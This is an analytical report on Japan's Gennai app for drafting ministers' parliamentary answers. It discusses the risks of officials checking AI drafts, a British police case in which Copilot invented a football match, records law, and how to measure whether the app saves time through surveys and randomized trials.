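Reading the source documents seems to matter a great deal when checking an AI's answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers judge whether factual claims were true. Some read passages found by a search engine, and others read a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and those with explanations were much faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to believe it. Giving people both worked no better than giving them the passages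 alone.

That result supports the agency's insistence on source documents. It is also a reason to be careful with the app's summaries, because an official who checks a draft against the model's own summary is much like the workers who read only explanations.

A larger experiment suggests that professional skill does not solve the problem. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. They gave some of them a business problem designed so that the AI would probably get it wrong, although a careful reader of the interviews and figures that came with it could solve it. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it. The model, GPT-4, was much weaker than those now on Gennai, which would make fewer such mistakes. But that can also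 make people less watchful, because an official who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

These participants were presumably not working in the middle of the night. An official who got up at seven and worked until 01:27, the average finishing time in spring 2026, had been awake for more than 18 hours. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) tested 40 people's hand-eye coordination, once while they stayed awake for 28 hours and once while they drank alcohol. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. The comparison is loose, because tracking a target on a screen is a different skill from reading a draft, but few people would want someone in that condition to be the only check on a minister's figures.

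Nobody seems to have tested how well tired officials check AI drafts of Diet answers. The agency could do so cheaply by planting errors in practice drafts and comparing how many errors officials find in the afternoon and after midnight.

Ministries can arrange the work so that less depends on the last reader. An official could check each fact as soon as the draft appears and record the source beside it, leaving only new or changed sentences for the end of the night. A second person who hasn't seen the app at work could read the figures and conditions. The education ministry gives drafting and correction to separate teams for busy bills, which would suit this well. The briefing before the sitting is another chance to check the answer, since the minister and some of the staff have slept by then. But if they find a mistake in wording that three ministries agreed at midnight, they have very little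 time to negotiate a new text.

### A football match that never happened

There appears to be no publicly known case of AI putting a false statement into a minister's answer in the Diet. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because Diet answers contained errors long before Gennai, and a lawmaker who finds one usually cannot tell whether a model or a person introduced it.

The closest well-known case comes from Britain. In late 2025 West Midlands Police supported a decision to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. The force's supporting material mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. When the House of Commons' Home Affairs Committee asked about this, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, said that the force did not use AI and attributed the error to an ordinary web search. The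 error had in fact come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and in January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct his answer. He apologised, and retired within days.

The agency's rule is meant to catch hallucinations like the invented match, and anyone who had looked up the fixture would have found the error. The wrong answer to the committee had a different cause. Guildford did not know how his force had produced the material, so he gave Parliament a second false statement while explaining the first.

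A Japanese minister could easily end up in the same position. Gennai's audit records may not cover changes that other ministries made in the exported Word file, and the file may show only the final text when a lawmaker asks where a figure came from. If the file gave a source beside each figure and marked the passages first drafted by AI, the minister's staff could answer that question before the committee adjourned for the day.

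## Whether AI on both sides would empty parliamentary debate

A question in the Diet can be useful even if the minister's reply is dull, because ministry officials preparing the reply have to find out what is happening and sometimes decide what the government wants to do about it. Critics fear that this work will disappear if lawmakers use AI to write their questions and officials use it to write the answers.

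Suppose a minister promised last year to study raising a childcare subsidy. A lawmaker asks a chatbot for questions about childcare. It finds the promise in the Diet's minutes and suggests asking how the study is going, and the lawmaker sends that question to the ministry. The ministry's drafting app finds the same promise and drafts an answer saying that the government continues to study the matter carefully. An official sees that the draft matches the minutes and passes it on. The minister reads it out, although nobody has checked whether the study ever began.

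A newspaper editorial criticised the government's plan on 31 May 2026, four days after Matsumoto told the upper house that Gennai had drafted his answer. SendTech Times, which summarises the dispute without naming the newspaper, reports that the editorial called for lawmakers to submit their questions earlier to reduce the burden on officials. Judging from Matsumoto's reply, it also warned that debate would lose its meaning if both sides relied on AI.

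Matsumoto agreed with both points at his press conference on 2 June. He said that questions sometimes arrived at six or seven in the evening and that the work could last until late at night even with Gennai. He objected, however, to the idea that Gennai writes answers only from the internet, since it also draws on government material. Using that material makes a false statement less likely, but it does not help with the childcare example, where the app used the official minutes and nobody checked what the ministry was doing.

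On the main objection, he said that the government should avoid using AI text unchanged "as far as possible", and that any text it did use directly would need even more detailed checking. He added that ministers read out prepared answers in plenary sittings, but that in committee he spoke in his own words.

This reply depends heavily on the minister knowing the subject well enough to depart from the text, and one who took office three weeks ago may not dare to. Matsumoto was describing his own habit, and by November the digital minister was Furukawa, according to the Digital Agency's *Press room*. The agency's October rule against adopting drafts unchanged applies under any minister, but an official can satisfy it by correcting a few words without reconsidering the policy.

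### Lawmakers who write questions with AI

Lawmakers tried using AI in parliamentary debate before ministers did. In March 2023 Kazuma Nakatani of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party asked ChatGPT what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the lower house. He used the replies to form questions for Prime Minister Fumio Kishida about a bill on COVID-19 policy, the Taipei Times reports. He asked, for example, whether Kishida thought he had listened enough to local governments and health workers, and how they were responding to the bill. Kishida answered from a text that officials had helped to prepare.

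The question was reasonable, but a lawmaker could ask it about almost any bill, and a minister could answer by listing some meetings. Current models can write much more specific questions, especially if the lawmaker gives them the bill and the minutes.

Some lawmakers now go much further than Nakatani, according to the political analyst Masatoshi Honda (2026), who once worked as secretary to a deputy chief cabinet secretary. In his September column *政治家たちのAI依存* ("Politicians' dependence on AI"), he writes that some have AI write entire greeting speeches and question scripts. One young lawmaker admitted being unable to stop using it. A veteran complained that AI was becoming the lawmaker and the lawmaker its secretary. Honda names neither of them and gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

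Honda does not object to lawmakers using AI for research, but he fears that those who depend on it for their words will lose the ability to persuade anyone without a script.

AI could also make questioning sharper. Brotman (2026), an American media law scholar, wants to use it in US congressional hearings, where it would keep track of every earlier contradiction and could always generate another follow-up question. In the Diet, Shiori Yamao embarrassed the justice minister in 2020 with an answer from 1981. With AI, a lawmaker with a small staff could now find such an exchange in minutes.

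Officials could find it just as quickly and give the minister an explanation. The lawmaker would lose the advantage of surprise, but the committee could spend its time judging the explanation. For questions of this kind, AI on both sides might improve the debate.

Several opposition parties also want access to the technology. The cross-party study group on AI and democracy proposed that lawmakers and the staff of both houses should be able to use Gennai, or that the Diet should have its own system. Its members come from seven parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party and the Centrist Reform Alliance, which submitted the most written questions in the upper and lower house respectively during the 2026 special session. The group gave the proposal to the heads of both houses on 24 July, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform* (2026). The heads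 said the houses' steering committees would discuss it.

If lawmakers used Gennai, the opposition would prepare its questions in software run by an agency under a cabinet minister. Government staff investigating a fault might then see a lawmaker's questions before the lawmaker had given notice of them. A separate system would avoid this, though it would cost more. The study group also wants people to make the final check on AI output, and wants the Diet to manage the logs and protect political neutrality.

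### Whether cheaper questions cancel the saving

If AI makes questions easier to write, officials may have to answer more of them. Suppose each answer takes two hours of officials' time, one to write it and one to check, agree on and approve it. If the app halves the writing time, the total falls to 90 minutes. That saves a quarter of the time, but the saving disappears if officials have to prepare a third more answers.

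If the app cuts the time per answer by a fraction *s*, the total work returns to its old level once the number of answers has grown by *s*/(1 − *s*). An 11 percent increase in answers would cancel a 10 percent time saving, and a doubling would cancel a 50 percent saving.

The time limit on a lawmaker's speech does little to limit officials' work, because they prepare for every question in the notice. A lawmaker who sends 20 questions from a chatbot instead of 10 of their own might double a division's work that evening and then ask only five.

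Written questions are even more exposed to a surge, because lawmakers don't need speaking time to submit them. There is no sign of one so far. Jiji Press reports that lower house members submitted 42 written questions in the special session of 2026, compared with more than 150 in each ordinary session from 2022 to 2024.

That fall is little evidence of AI's effect, because the number of questions evidently depends far more on who sits in the house than on how easily they can write. Jiji Press links the fall to the defeat of many opposition lawmakers in the February election, and members of the ruling parties submitted no written questions in the special session. Junya Ogawa, leader of the Centrist Reform Alliance, partly blamed the loss of former Constitutional Democratic Party members who had submitted many questions.

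Notices of oral questions have not surged either. The personnel bureau's counts average about 45 notices per calendar day in spring 2024, 42 in 2025 and 40 in 2026. But the bureau counts each lawmaker's turn as one notice, so the figures would not change if AI doubled the length of every list of questions. The number of answers per notice would be a better warning sign. The study group has proposed an electronic system that would record the content and time of each notice, making longer lists easy to detect.

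Ogawa fears that the Diet is losing its ability to hold the government to account because lawmakers now ask too little. If AI helped a smaller opposition ask more good questions, the public might benefit even if officials went home no earlier. But a large number of vague questions from a chatbot would keep officials just as late and give the public little information.

### Officials already write the answers

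Ministers were reading out answers written by officials long before Gennai. In 2025, Ministry of Justice officials wrote even the minister's agreement with Katsuo Yakura in advance. If the drafting app writes the first draft of such an answer and officials revise it, the minister's role hardly changes.

People also complained about the quality of debate before the plan existed. The Japan News editorial *Diet Houses' Budget Committees* (November 2025) objected that opposition nitpicking still featured prominently. More recently, Yuki Honda, a professor of education at the University of Tokyo, said that Prime Minister Takaichi relied on rote, formulaic answers to get through questioning, and Taku Yamazoe, the Japanese Communist Party's policy chief, accused her of often dodging questions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both criticisms in *Japanese PM Takaichi criticized over parliamentary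 attendance, responses* (2026), and neither concerns AI.

The argument that little has changed works well for routine questions. If a lawmaker asks how many families receive a subsidy, the answer depends on the ministry's statistics, and it makes no difference whether an official or an AI drafted it.

AI drafting works less well when writing the answer would have made somebody think. An official who has to describe the progress of the childcare study from scratch may realise that they know nothing about it and call a colleague, which they have less reason to do if they are given a complete paragraph. 日本時事新聞 reports that the agency wants officials to spend less time gathering material and more on the purpose of the question and the background to the policy. If they do, they may make more such calls than before. But a ministry that has a finished text can easily assume that it has also made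 the decision.

Human drafters can also disagree with what they are told to write. An official who thinks a promised study is a pretence can tell a superior. The app can flag a promise that conflicts with an old answer, but it has no access to officials' informal arguments.

The same app could also suggest the same cautious sentence to officials in 26 ministries and agencies, who have their own habits of phrasing. If six ministers all promise to "study" something, lawmakers may find it harder to tell which ministries mean it. Once such a sentence is in the app's document library, the model's wording could become standard across the government.

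Chen Jingjing (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects the effect to spread beyond Japan. In *日本はガバメントAIに何を入力したのか* ("What did Japan put into its government AI?"), a hostile commentary on the *People's Daily* website, Chen argues that AI-drafted answers will enter official publications and that other models will then absorb them as authoritative sources. This could happen, because the Diet's minutes are public and developers collect such text. But the models would also absorb a misleading answer written by a person.

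The rest of Chen's case is weaker. Chen sees the 1947 starting date of Gennai's document collection as a deliberate attempt to leave out Japan's wartime record. But the present constitution dates from that year, and Diet members have debated the war in the decades since. Chen also gives no example of an answer that Gennai distorted.

### Debate without a script

Masatoshi Honda's remedy is more unscripted debate, which committees already allow to some extent. In committee, a lawmaker can ask the minister what the childcare study has found, who is running it and when it will end. A minister who knows only the prepared sentence will soon struggle to answer.

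The drafting app could weaken this test, because it suggests follow-up questions and officials can prepare a reply to each. A lawmaker could likewise ask a chatbot what to say after each possible answer. The two sides might then get through several turns without either having to think. They would still be vulnerable to a question that neither model had predicted, and a lawmaker who listens to the reply can usually find one.

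Lawmakers and ministers might also use AI during the exchange itself. The study group wants questioners and ministers in committee to be able to use the communication functions of their devices. A lawmaker could then get a follow-up question from AI while the minister was still speaking, and the minister's staff could send an AI-drafted reply to a tablet. The group suggests adopting a British House of Commons rule against continually reading from a screen. That would discourage the most obvious abuse, though ministers in Japan already read at length from paper.

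The group points out that 40 of 53 chambers in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, allowed devices in both plenary and committee sittings in 2019. But members could not yet have a chatbot write their next question then.

The Diet already has a less scripted format, a debate in which opposition leaders question the prime minister directly and the prime minister can question them in return. In 2025 the ruling and opposition parties agreed to hold one every month from April to June. According to Xinhua, by early July 2026 Takaichi had attended only one that year, in May. If the prime minister took part more often, the Diet could rely less on prepared texts without making any rule about AI.

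### What the Diet is told about AI

No rule appears to require a minister to tell the Diet that AI helped draft an answer. Matsumoto disclosed it in May because Mizuho Umemura asked. On 2 June he said officials had used Gennai to prepare answers for recent committee and plenary sittings, so lawmakers had probably heard other AI-assisted answers without knowing.

Ministers could announce each use of AI, but lawmakers would soon learn little from the announcements if officials prepare most answers with the app. Lawmakers would learn more by asking whether an answer repeats an existing position or contains a new decision, and who made that decision. A minister who cannot answer either question has probably relied too much on the draft, whether a person or AI wrote it.

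Lawmakers do not appear to have a duty of disclosure either. Nakatani volunteered to the Diet that he had used ChatGPT, while the people Masatoshi Honda describes remain anonymous. The case for a duty is weaker for lawmakers than for the government, because a lawmaker's question does not commit the state to anything. Voters may still want to know whether their representative wrote the question.

### Prompts and drafts as public records

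What outsiders can discover later depends mainly on two laws. The Public Records and Archives Management Act governs what ministries must keep, and the information disclosure law governs what people can request from them. Both cover documents, including electronic ones, that officials make or obtain at work and that the organisation holds for its staff to use. Both laws are older than ChatGPT, so their application to an AI system is partly a matter of interpretation:

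| Material | Probably a public record? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer sheet | Yes | The ministry uses it to brief the minister |
| An AI draft shared with colleagues or saved in the library | Yes | Other officials work from it |
| A prompt that one official types and discards | Unclear | The ministry could call it a private working note |
| Gennai's audit records | Yes | The Digital Agency keeps them to oversee the system |

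Some finished answers are already public. The sheet for Yakura's question, for example, is on a lawyer's website. Prompts would be harder to obtain. Someone who wanted to know how the health ministry had prepared an answer might have to ask the Digital Agency for the prompts, because the ministry might not have a record of them.

In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Japanese law differs, but the case makes it harder to argue that conversations with a chatbot are inherently private.

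Even if a prompt is a public record, ministries may not keep it for long. Government guidelines let them keep some intermediate documents for less than a year if the documents had no effect on the final decision. The Digital Agency publishes a record of the files it disposes of after such short periods. A ministry can also refuse to release internal discussions if doing so would unfairly harm a frank exchange of views. An AI draft that officials rejected might well fall under both rules.

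Deleting a prompt that records a decision would be harder to justify. The public records law also requires ministries to document how they reached their decisions, except in minor matters. If an official tells the app that the minister will refuse to raise the childcare subsidy and wants to sound sympathetic, that instruction may be the clearest written evidence that the ministry had already decided. In the Diet's minutes, the minister might say only that the government was continuing to study the matter.

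## How to tell whether it saves time and improves answers

The Digital Agency has released one figure on how officials judge the drafting app. About 80 percent of those who answered a questionnaire after trying the prototype said they wanted to use the app, 日本時事新聞 reports. The figure comes from the evaluators, 102 experienced officials who were helping to develop the app. The agency does not appear to have said how many people answered, or whether they included the 39 younger officials who tried the prototype in three-hour workshops in July 2026.

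An official might want the app even if it doesn't produce finished answers sooner or with fewer mistakes. It might find old answers faster than a keyword search, or the official might find correcting a poor draft late at night less daunting than starting with an empty page. The evaluators had also volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Still, the figure is mildly encouraging, because people with years of experience in Diet work would soon have noticed if the drafts were useless. Officials would also ignore a tool they disliked, however well it performed in tests.

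Better evidence could come from the autumn session. The agency is using the trial to examine whether the app is effective, how easy it is to use and how good its output is. It does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. After the session, the agency will have only a few weeks to study the results before full service begins.

The Digital Agency could judge the app by whether it eases the three difficulties in preparing answers listed in the agency's August presentation: the shortage of time, the need for accuracy and consistency, and the lack of room to think hard about policy, which the agency calls "essential thinking". Officials can time their work and count errors, but deeper thinking is much harder to measure. The agency does not appear to have set a public target for any of the three. Ministries' regular reports to the agency already have a place for one,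 since they must state whether each AI system has a numerical target, a descriptive one or none.

### The first survey of Gennai users

Much more is known about Gennai as a whole. From 21 August to 18 September 2026, the agency ran an online survey of officials at the bodies that use the platform, and 6,439 replied. The replies do not cover daily use of the drafting app, which opened on 30 October, the day the agency published the results.

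About 62 percent of the respondents worked in regional offices, where officials rarely write answers for ministers, so the survey is a better guide to ordinary office work than to drafting answers in a ministry division the night before a committee meets.

日本時事新聞 points out that the 71.7 percent satisfaction rate covers only the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least once a week. Of these, 16.0 percent were very satisfied and 55.7 percent somewhat satisfied. Another 2,012 people, or 31.2 percent of all respondents, had registered but rarely or never used it, and 1,349 had not registered. Just over half of respondents were therefore not regular users, and the agency did not ask them about satisfaction or time saved.

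The same 3,078 people supplied the estimate that Gennai saves an average of 1.83 hours a week. They chose a range for the change in their weekly working time on tasks for which they used Gennai. The agency then replaced each range with its midpoint and took the average:

| Reported weekly change | Share of regular users | Hours counted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved 10 hours or more | 3.2% | 10 | 0.320 |
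| Saved 5 to 10 hours | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.390 |
| Saved 3 to 5 hours | 10.9% | 4 | 0.436 |
| Saved 1 to 3 hours | 35.1% | 2 | 0.702 |
| Changed by less than an hour | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Did not know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Added 1 to 3 hours | 0.6% | −2 | −0.012 |
| Added 3 hours or more | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |

The contributions add up to 1.833 hours, or about 110 minutes. The first four rows account for the 54.4 percent who reported saving at least an hour.

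The method is not precise enough to justify the second decimal place. The average would have been about 1.2 hours if everyone who reported a saving had been at the bottom of their range, and about 2.4 hours if they had been at the top, still counting the open-ended group as saving ten hours. The 8.4 percent who reported saving five hours or more account for nearly two-fifths of the average.

It would also be a mistake to multiply the regular users' 1.83 hours by the 180,000 people with access. If the other respondents saved nothing, the average across everyone who replied was about 53 minutes. The average for all 180,000 could be lower if people who like the tool were more likely to reply, or higher if the busiest users had no time to reply.

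### What people can report about their own time

A greater weakness is that respondents had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. An official remembers the draft that appeared in 30 seconds more easily than the 20 minutes spent correcting it, and may also feel that the agency running the survey wants good news.

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show how much time Gennai saves now. But the developers' mistake had little to do with the quality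 of the tools. The officials had a harder judgement to make, because they had to average a whole week from memory, while the developers were judging work they had just finished.

The replies to other questions suggest that using AI saved time in some ways and took time in others. Nearly half of the regular users (1,498) said they could produce a first draft faster and no longer had to start from nothing, which is the kind of help the drafting app is meant to give. But 949 had received inaccurate or unreliable answers, and 627 had spent effort reworking output they could not use as it was. Another 304 had hesitated over what they were allowed to type in, which also takes time, though few people would remember to subtract it when estimating how much time they saved.

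Measuring hours per week can also miss a benefit. One respondent described finishing a set of guidelines in about three months without a contractor, when outside firms used to take six months to a year. The official may have worked just as many hours each week, but the ministry got the guidelines sooner and didn't have to pay a firm to write them. Others used the time they saved to study a question more thoroughly. That could be the best possible result for Diet answers, but a survey about shorter hours would record it as no change.

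Time savings can also shift work between people. Some officials feared that colleagues who could not or would not use AI would pass their work to those who did. A division might then prepare its answers in the same total time while its most capable young official stayed later.

The agency plans a second survey for about January 2027. The drafting app's contribution will be hard to isolate in that survey because the agency opened its environment for building AI agents on 20 October, only ten days before the app. A general rise in reported time savings could come from either tool, or from staff getting more practice. The agency could make the app's effect clearer by asking people who have prepared a Diet answer since October a separate set of questions about their most recent answer, instead of about a typical week.

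### Two months of falling use

The Digital Agency's 2025 figures for its own staff show why counting how often people use a tool is not enough either. Employees who tried Gennai in its first three months used it about 70 times each on average, but use varied widely, with 178 people using it fewer than five times and 184 using it at least 100 times. About half of the section heads never used it.

That last figure matters for Diet answers because section heads approve them. Someone who has never noticed a language model's mistake may not know what to look for in an AI-written draft. The figures are more than a year old, and the government has since pressed senior officials to use AI, so the gap may have narrowed.

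In the week of 26 May 2025, 350 people used Gennai 6,907 times. In the week of 21 July, 351 people used it 3,916 times, a little over half as many. They might have been losing interest, but they might also have learned to get a good result in one attempt instead of three, or had less to do after the Diet session ended in June. The agency lists the Diet calendar, staff transfers and growing skill among the possible influences. Likewise, if officials use the drafting app less often next spring, the drafts may have improved or officials may have given up on them.

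At the end of July 2025, the agency also surveyed 110 employees, 12 of whom hardly ever or never used Gennai. Of the 110, 87 (79.1 percent) said it contributed to efficiency, although only 24 of those said it contributed a great deal. This is the source of the claim, repeated by Apolitical, that about 80 percent of staff felt the platform had helped their work. It is separate from the finding that 80 percent of evaluators wanted the drafting app.

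The agency has sometimes estimated savings for a particular job. In 2025 the agriculture ministry had more than 8,000 replies to a survey of rice growers and over 20 hypotheses to test on them. The agency did the analysis with AI and estimated that about three days' work had replaced about two months' work by one official. Time saved on a job like this is easier to judge than time saved over "the past week", because the job has a clear beginning and end. But the two months is still an estimate, since nobody also did the analysis without AI.

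### When the last answer would be ready

The personnel bureau's surveys provide a measured starting point for the drafting app. In spring 2026 the nearly seven hours between the last question and the last finished answer came to 419 minutes and ended at 01:27 on average. How much earlier they might finish depends on three quantities that the government does not appear to have measured:

- *a*, the share of the interval that officials spend on searching and drafting
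- *b*, the fraction by which the app reduces that part
- *c*, the minutes of extra checking that AI drafts require

If the work happens in sequence, the time gained is 419 × *a* × *b* − *c* minutes, where *a* is the share of the 419-minute interval spent searching and drafting, *b* is the fraction of that time the app saves, and *c* is the extra minutes officials spend comparing the drafts with their sources. For example, if searching and drafting take 40 percent of the interval, or about 168 minutes, and the app halves this, it saves 84 minutes. With an extra 30 minutes of checking, the net gain is 54 minutes, and officials finish at 00:33.

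Other assumptions, all equally invented, give very different results:

| Case | Share spent on search and drafting | Reduction | Extra checking | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 60% | 60% | 20 min | 23:16 |
| Moderate gain | 40% | 50% | 30 min | 00:33 |
| No gain | 25% | 40% | 42 min | 01:27 |
| Loss | 25% | 30% | 60 min | 01:56 |

In the "no gain" case the app works as intended. It cuts searching and drafting from 105 minutes to 63, but officials use the 42 minutes they save for more checking. They would certainly notice the faster drafting, so an official who filled in a survey about drafting might report a saving even though nobody went home earlier.

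To finish by midnight, ministries would have to save 87 minutes. Under the moderate case's assumptions, the app would have to cut the time spent searching and drafting by about 70 percent instead of 50. Ministries could also meet the midnight target with a 50 percent cut if they approved answers half an hour faster, which doesn't require AI.

The formula overstates the app's benefit when officials are waiting for another ministry, because it treats every minute saved as a minute earlier that the work finishes. It can also understate the benefit, because it leaves out time saved by officials who finish before the last answer is ready.

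The app's effect will also be hard to see in the next Diet-work survey, because the average finishing time already varied by an hour between surveys before the app existed. An average of 00:33 in spring 2027 would be the earliest in the series, but only by a quarter of an hour, and a light legislative programme might explain it. An average of 01:15 would provide almost no evidence about whether the app saves time.

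### Trials in Britain and France

Britain has tested office AI on a similar scale. From October to December 2024, about 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which ministers presented as nearly two weeks per person per year, and 82 percent said they would not want to stop using it.

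The reported saving of 1.83 hours a week with Gennai is about 22 minutes a day, which is close to the other figure. This might mean that general AI tools save office workers around that much time. But both figures depend on people's impressions of their own work, so both could be too high for the same reason.

Over the same three months, the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its 1,000 Copilot licences. It collected diaries and interviews, and watched some people do set tasks with Copilot and others do them without it. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, and wrote emails a little faster. They produced presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. The observed groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain.

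In that department, 72 percent of users were satisfied with Copilot, almost the same share as among regular Gennai users. Yet the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time people saved had made the department more productive. About 70 percent of users can therefore be satisfied with a tool even when the organisation sees no measurable gain.

The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to about 3,500 staff between October 2024 and March 2025, then surveyed users and a comparison group of colleagues without a licence about how long they spent on routine tasks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, its analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This design is stronger than surveying only users, because nobody had to imagine working without the tool. But staff still reported their times from memory, and people who wanted a licence may have worked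 differently in ways the analysts didn't adjust for.

None of these trials concerned answers to parliament. The British government also has Parlex, which searches decades of parliamentary debate to help officials anticipate how lawmakers will react to a policy. Singapore's government has a tool that searches its parliament's record. Both resemble the search app more than the drafting app. No ministry outside Japan appears to have published measurements from a trial of AI that drafts ministers' answers, so Japan may have to produce this evidence itself.

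The French finance ministry comes closest. When parliament debates a budget, its members propose thousands of amendments in a few days. Officials must send each one to the right office, look for similar ones from the past and write a neutral summary for the file the minister uses in the chamber. To help them, the ministry's public finance directorate built a system called LLaMandement. It took an open model from the American company Meta and trained it further on about 15,000 amendments, each paired with an official's summary.

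Tax specialists then graded summaries of amendments. The specially trained model's summaries were clearly better than the original model's and came close to the officials' own standard. The directorate used the system on the budget bill in autumn 2023 and released the model and its training data a few months later so others could repeat the work.

The French result is encouraging for the parts of the Japanese process that condense existing text, such as analysing a long question or summarising an old exchange. It is a weaker guide to drafting, because an official can check a summary against one amendment but may need many documents to check an answer. The French officials also continued to decide whether the government should support each amendment. The evaluation mainly assessed the quality of the summaries, so it does not show how much earlier officials finished work.

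### A fair comparison on real questions

The simplest way to evaluate the app in Japan would be to add a column to the personnel bureau's survey showing whether officials used it. Ministries already record when work starts and finishes, so this would take very little extra work. But the results could easily be misleading, because officials will choose the app for the questions that suit it.

Suppose a routine answer takes one hour of work and a difficult one takes four, with or without the app. If 80 percent of the answers prepared with the app are routine, they take 1.6 hours on average. If only 20 percent of the answers prepared without it are routine, they take 3.4 hours on average. The app would seem to cut the work by more than half, even though it saved no time.

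Random assignment removes this problem. Once a division has received a question, someone could sort it by type, such as a request for statistics, a request to explain a bill or a demand for a new commitment. A computer could then decide at random whether officials may use the drafting app for it, while keeping each type equally common among questions with and without the app. Officials would still use Gennai's chat and search tools for questions without the app, so that savings these older tools already provide are not attributed to the new one.

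Ministries would want to exempt some questions, such as those about a disaster or a delicate negotiation. They could do this before the computer assigned the questions, and publish how many they had exempted. If they could withdraw questions afterwards, they might withdraw mostly those the app was doing badly on.

Officials would have to record the time of everyone who worked on the answer, including people in other ministries. If the app saves the writer 40 minutes but each of four reviewers needs 12 minutes more, the government loses eight minutes of staff time. The writer would still call the app a success, because it shortened their own work. Start and end times recorded in the app would not show the loss either, because reviewers may work in an exported Word file.

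The test should also record when each answer was ready, because total work and finishing time don't always rise or fall together. For example, having four people check different parts of an answer at once might take more staff time but let everyone leave earlier.

To judge quality, former officials and people who have worked for lawmakers could rate the approved answers without knowing which ones began as AI drafts. They might consider whether each answer addresses the lawmaker's question, whether the sources support it, and whether it makes a promise that nobody had decided to make. At least two people should rate each answer separately, because they will sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. The raters should also guess which answers began as AI drafts. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, their opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings.

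Raters can find a well-written answer convincing even when a figure in it is wrong, so the test also needs someone to check a sample of the answers against original documents. The checker should have had no part in writing the answers and should work in the daytime, because people readily accept an AI's mistakes even when they are rested.

### How many answers the test would need

The government could measure time savings within one parliamentary session. Suppose an answer takes two hours of staff time on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the times vary) of 90 minutes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-minute saving by the usual statistical standard, the government would need about 560 answers drafted with the app and 560 without it. The bureau's spring 2026 survey counted more notices than that in under six weeks, and one notice can contain several questions,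 so a few ministries could probably supply enough answers.

Measuring a change in rare errors requires a much larger test. If ministers later had to correct 2 percent of answers, and the app reduced that to 1 percent, the government would need about 2,300 answers in each group to have the same chance of detecting the reduction. The real correction rate is probably below 2 percent, so the test would have to be even larger. Errors can also take years to emerge.

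The government should keep counting later corrections in both groups but not wait for them before judging the app. The independent check would find more mistakes, and sooner, including minor ones that no lawmaker mentions.

### If officials will not give up the app

By January every official with access to Gennai will be able to use the app, and a minister's staff may object if a trial randomly bars them from using it the night before a difficult committee. METR had a similar problem when it tried to repeat its study with newer tools. Some developers did not want to work without AI, and some did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the remaining tasks were no longer typical.

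The agency could instead choose at random which divisions receive training first, and compare them with the divisions that train later. Of the 3,361 respondents who rarely or never used Gennai, 1,166 said they didn't know how, which was the most common reason, and the agency already plans basic courses for them. It cannot train everyone in the same week, and nobody would lose access to anything.

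Suppose the training raises the share of answers prepared with the app from 30 to 60 percent and cuts average staff time across those divisions by six minutes per answer. If the training affects the work only by leading people to use the app, the six minutes come entirely from the extra 30 percent of answers, so the app saves an average of 20 minutes (6 ÷ 0.3) on each of those. This method needs many more answers than direct assignment, because most answers in the two groups are prepared the same way. It would also overstate the app's effect if the training taught officials other ways to work faster.

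Either test should continue beyond the first few weeks. Officials will be slow at first because the app is new to them, and its document library will contain little. By June they may be faster, but they may also be reading the sources less carefully than the agency requires.

A longer test could also address the agency's worry, raised in August, that depending too much on AI could weaken officials' critical thinking and skills. The agency wants younger officials in particular to learn the basics of their work thoroughly. After six months, newcomers trained with the app and newcomers trained without it could each prepare an answer without the app, and experienced colleagues could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the first group did noticeably worse, a ministry might have new officials write their first few dozen answers without the app, even if that meant working later.
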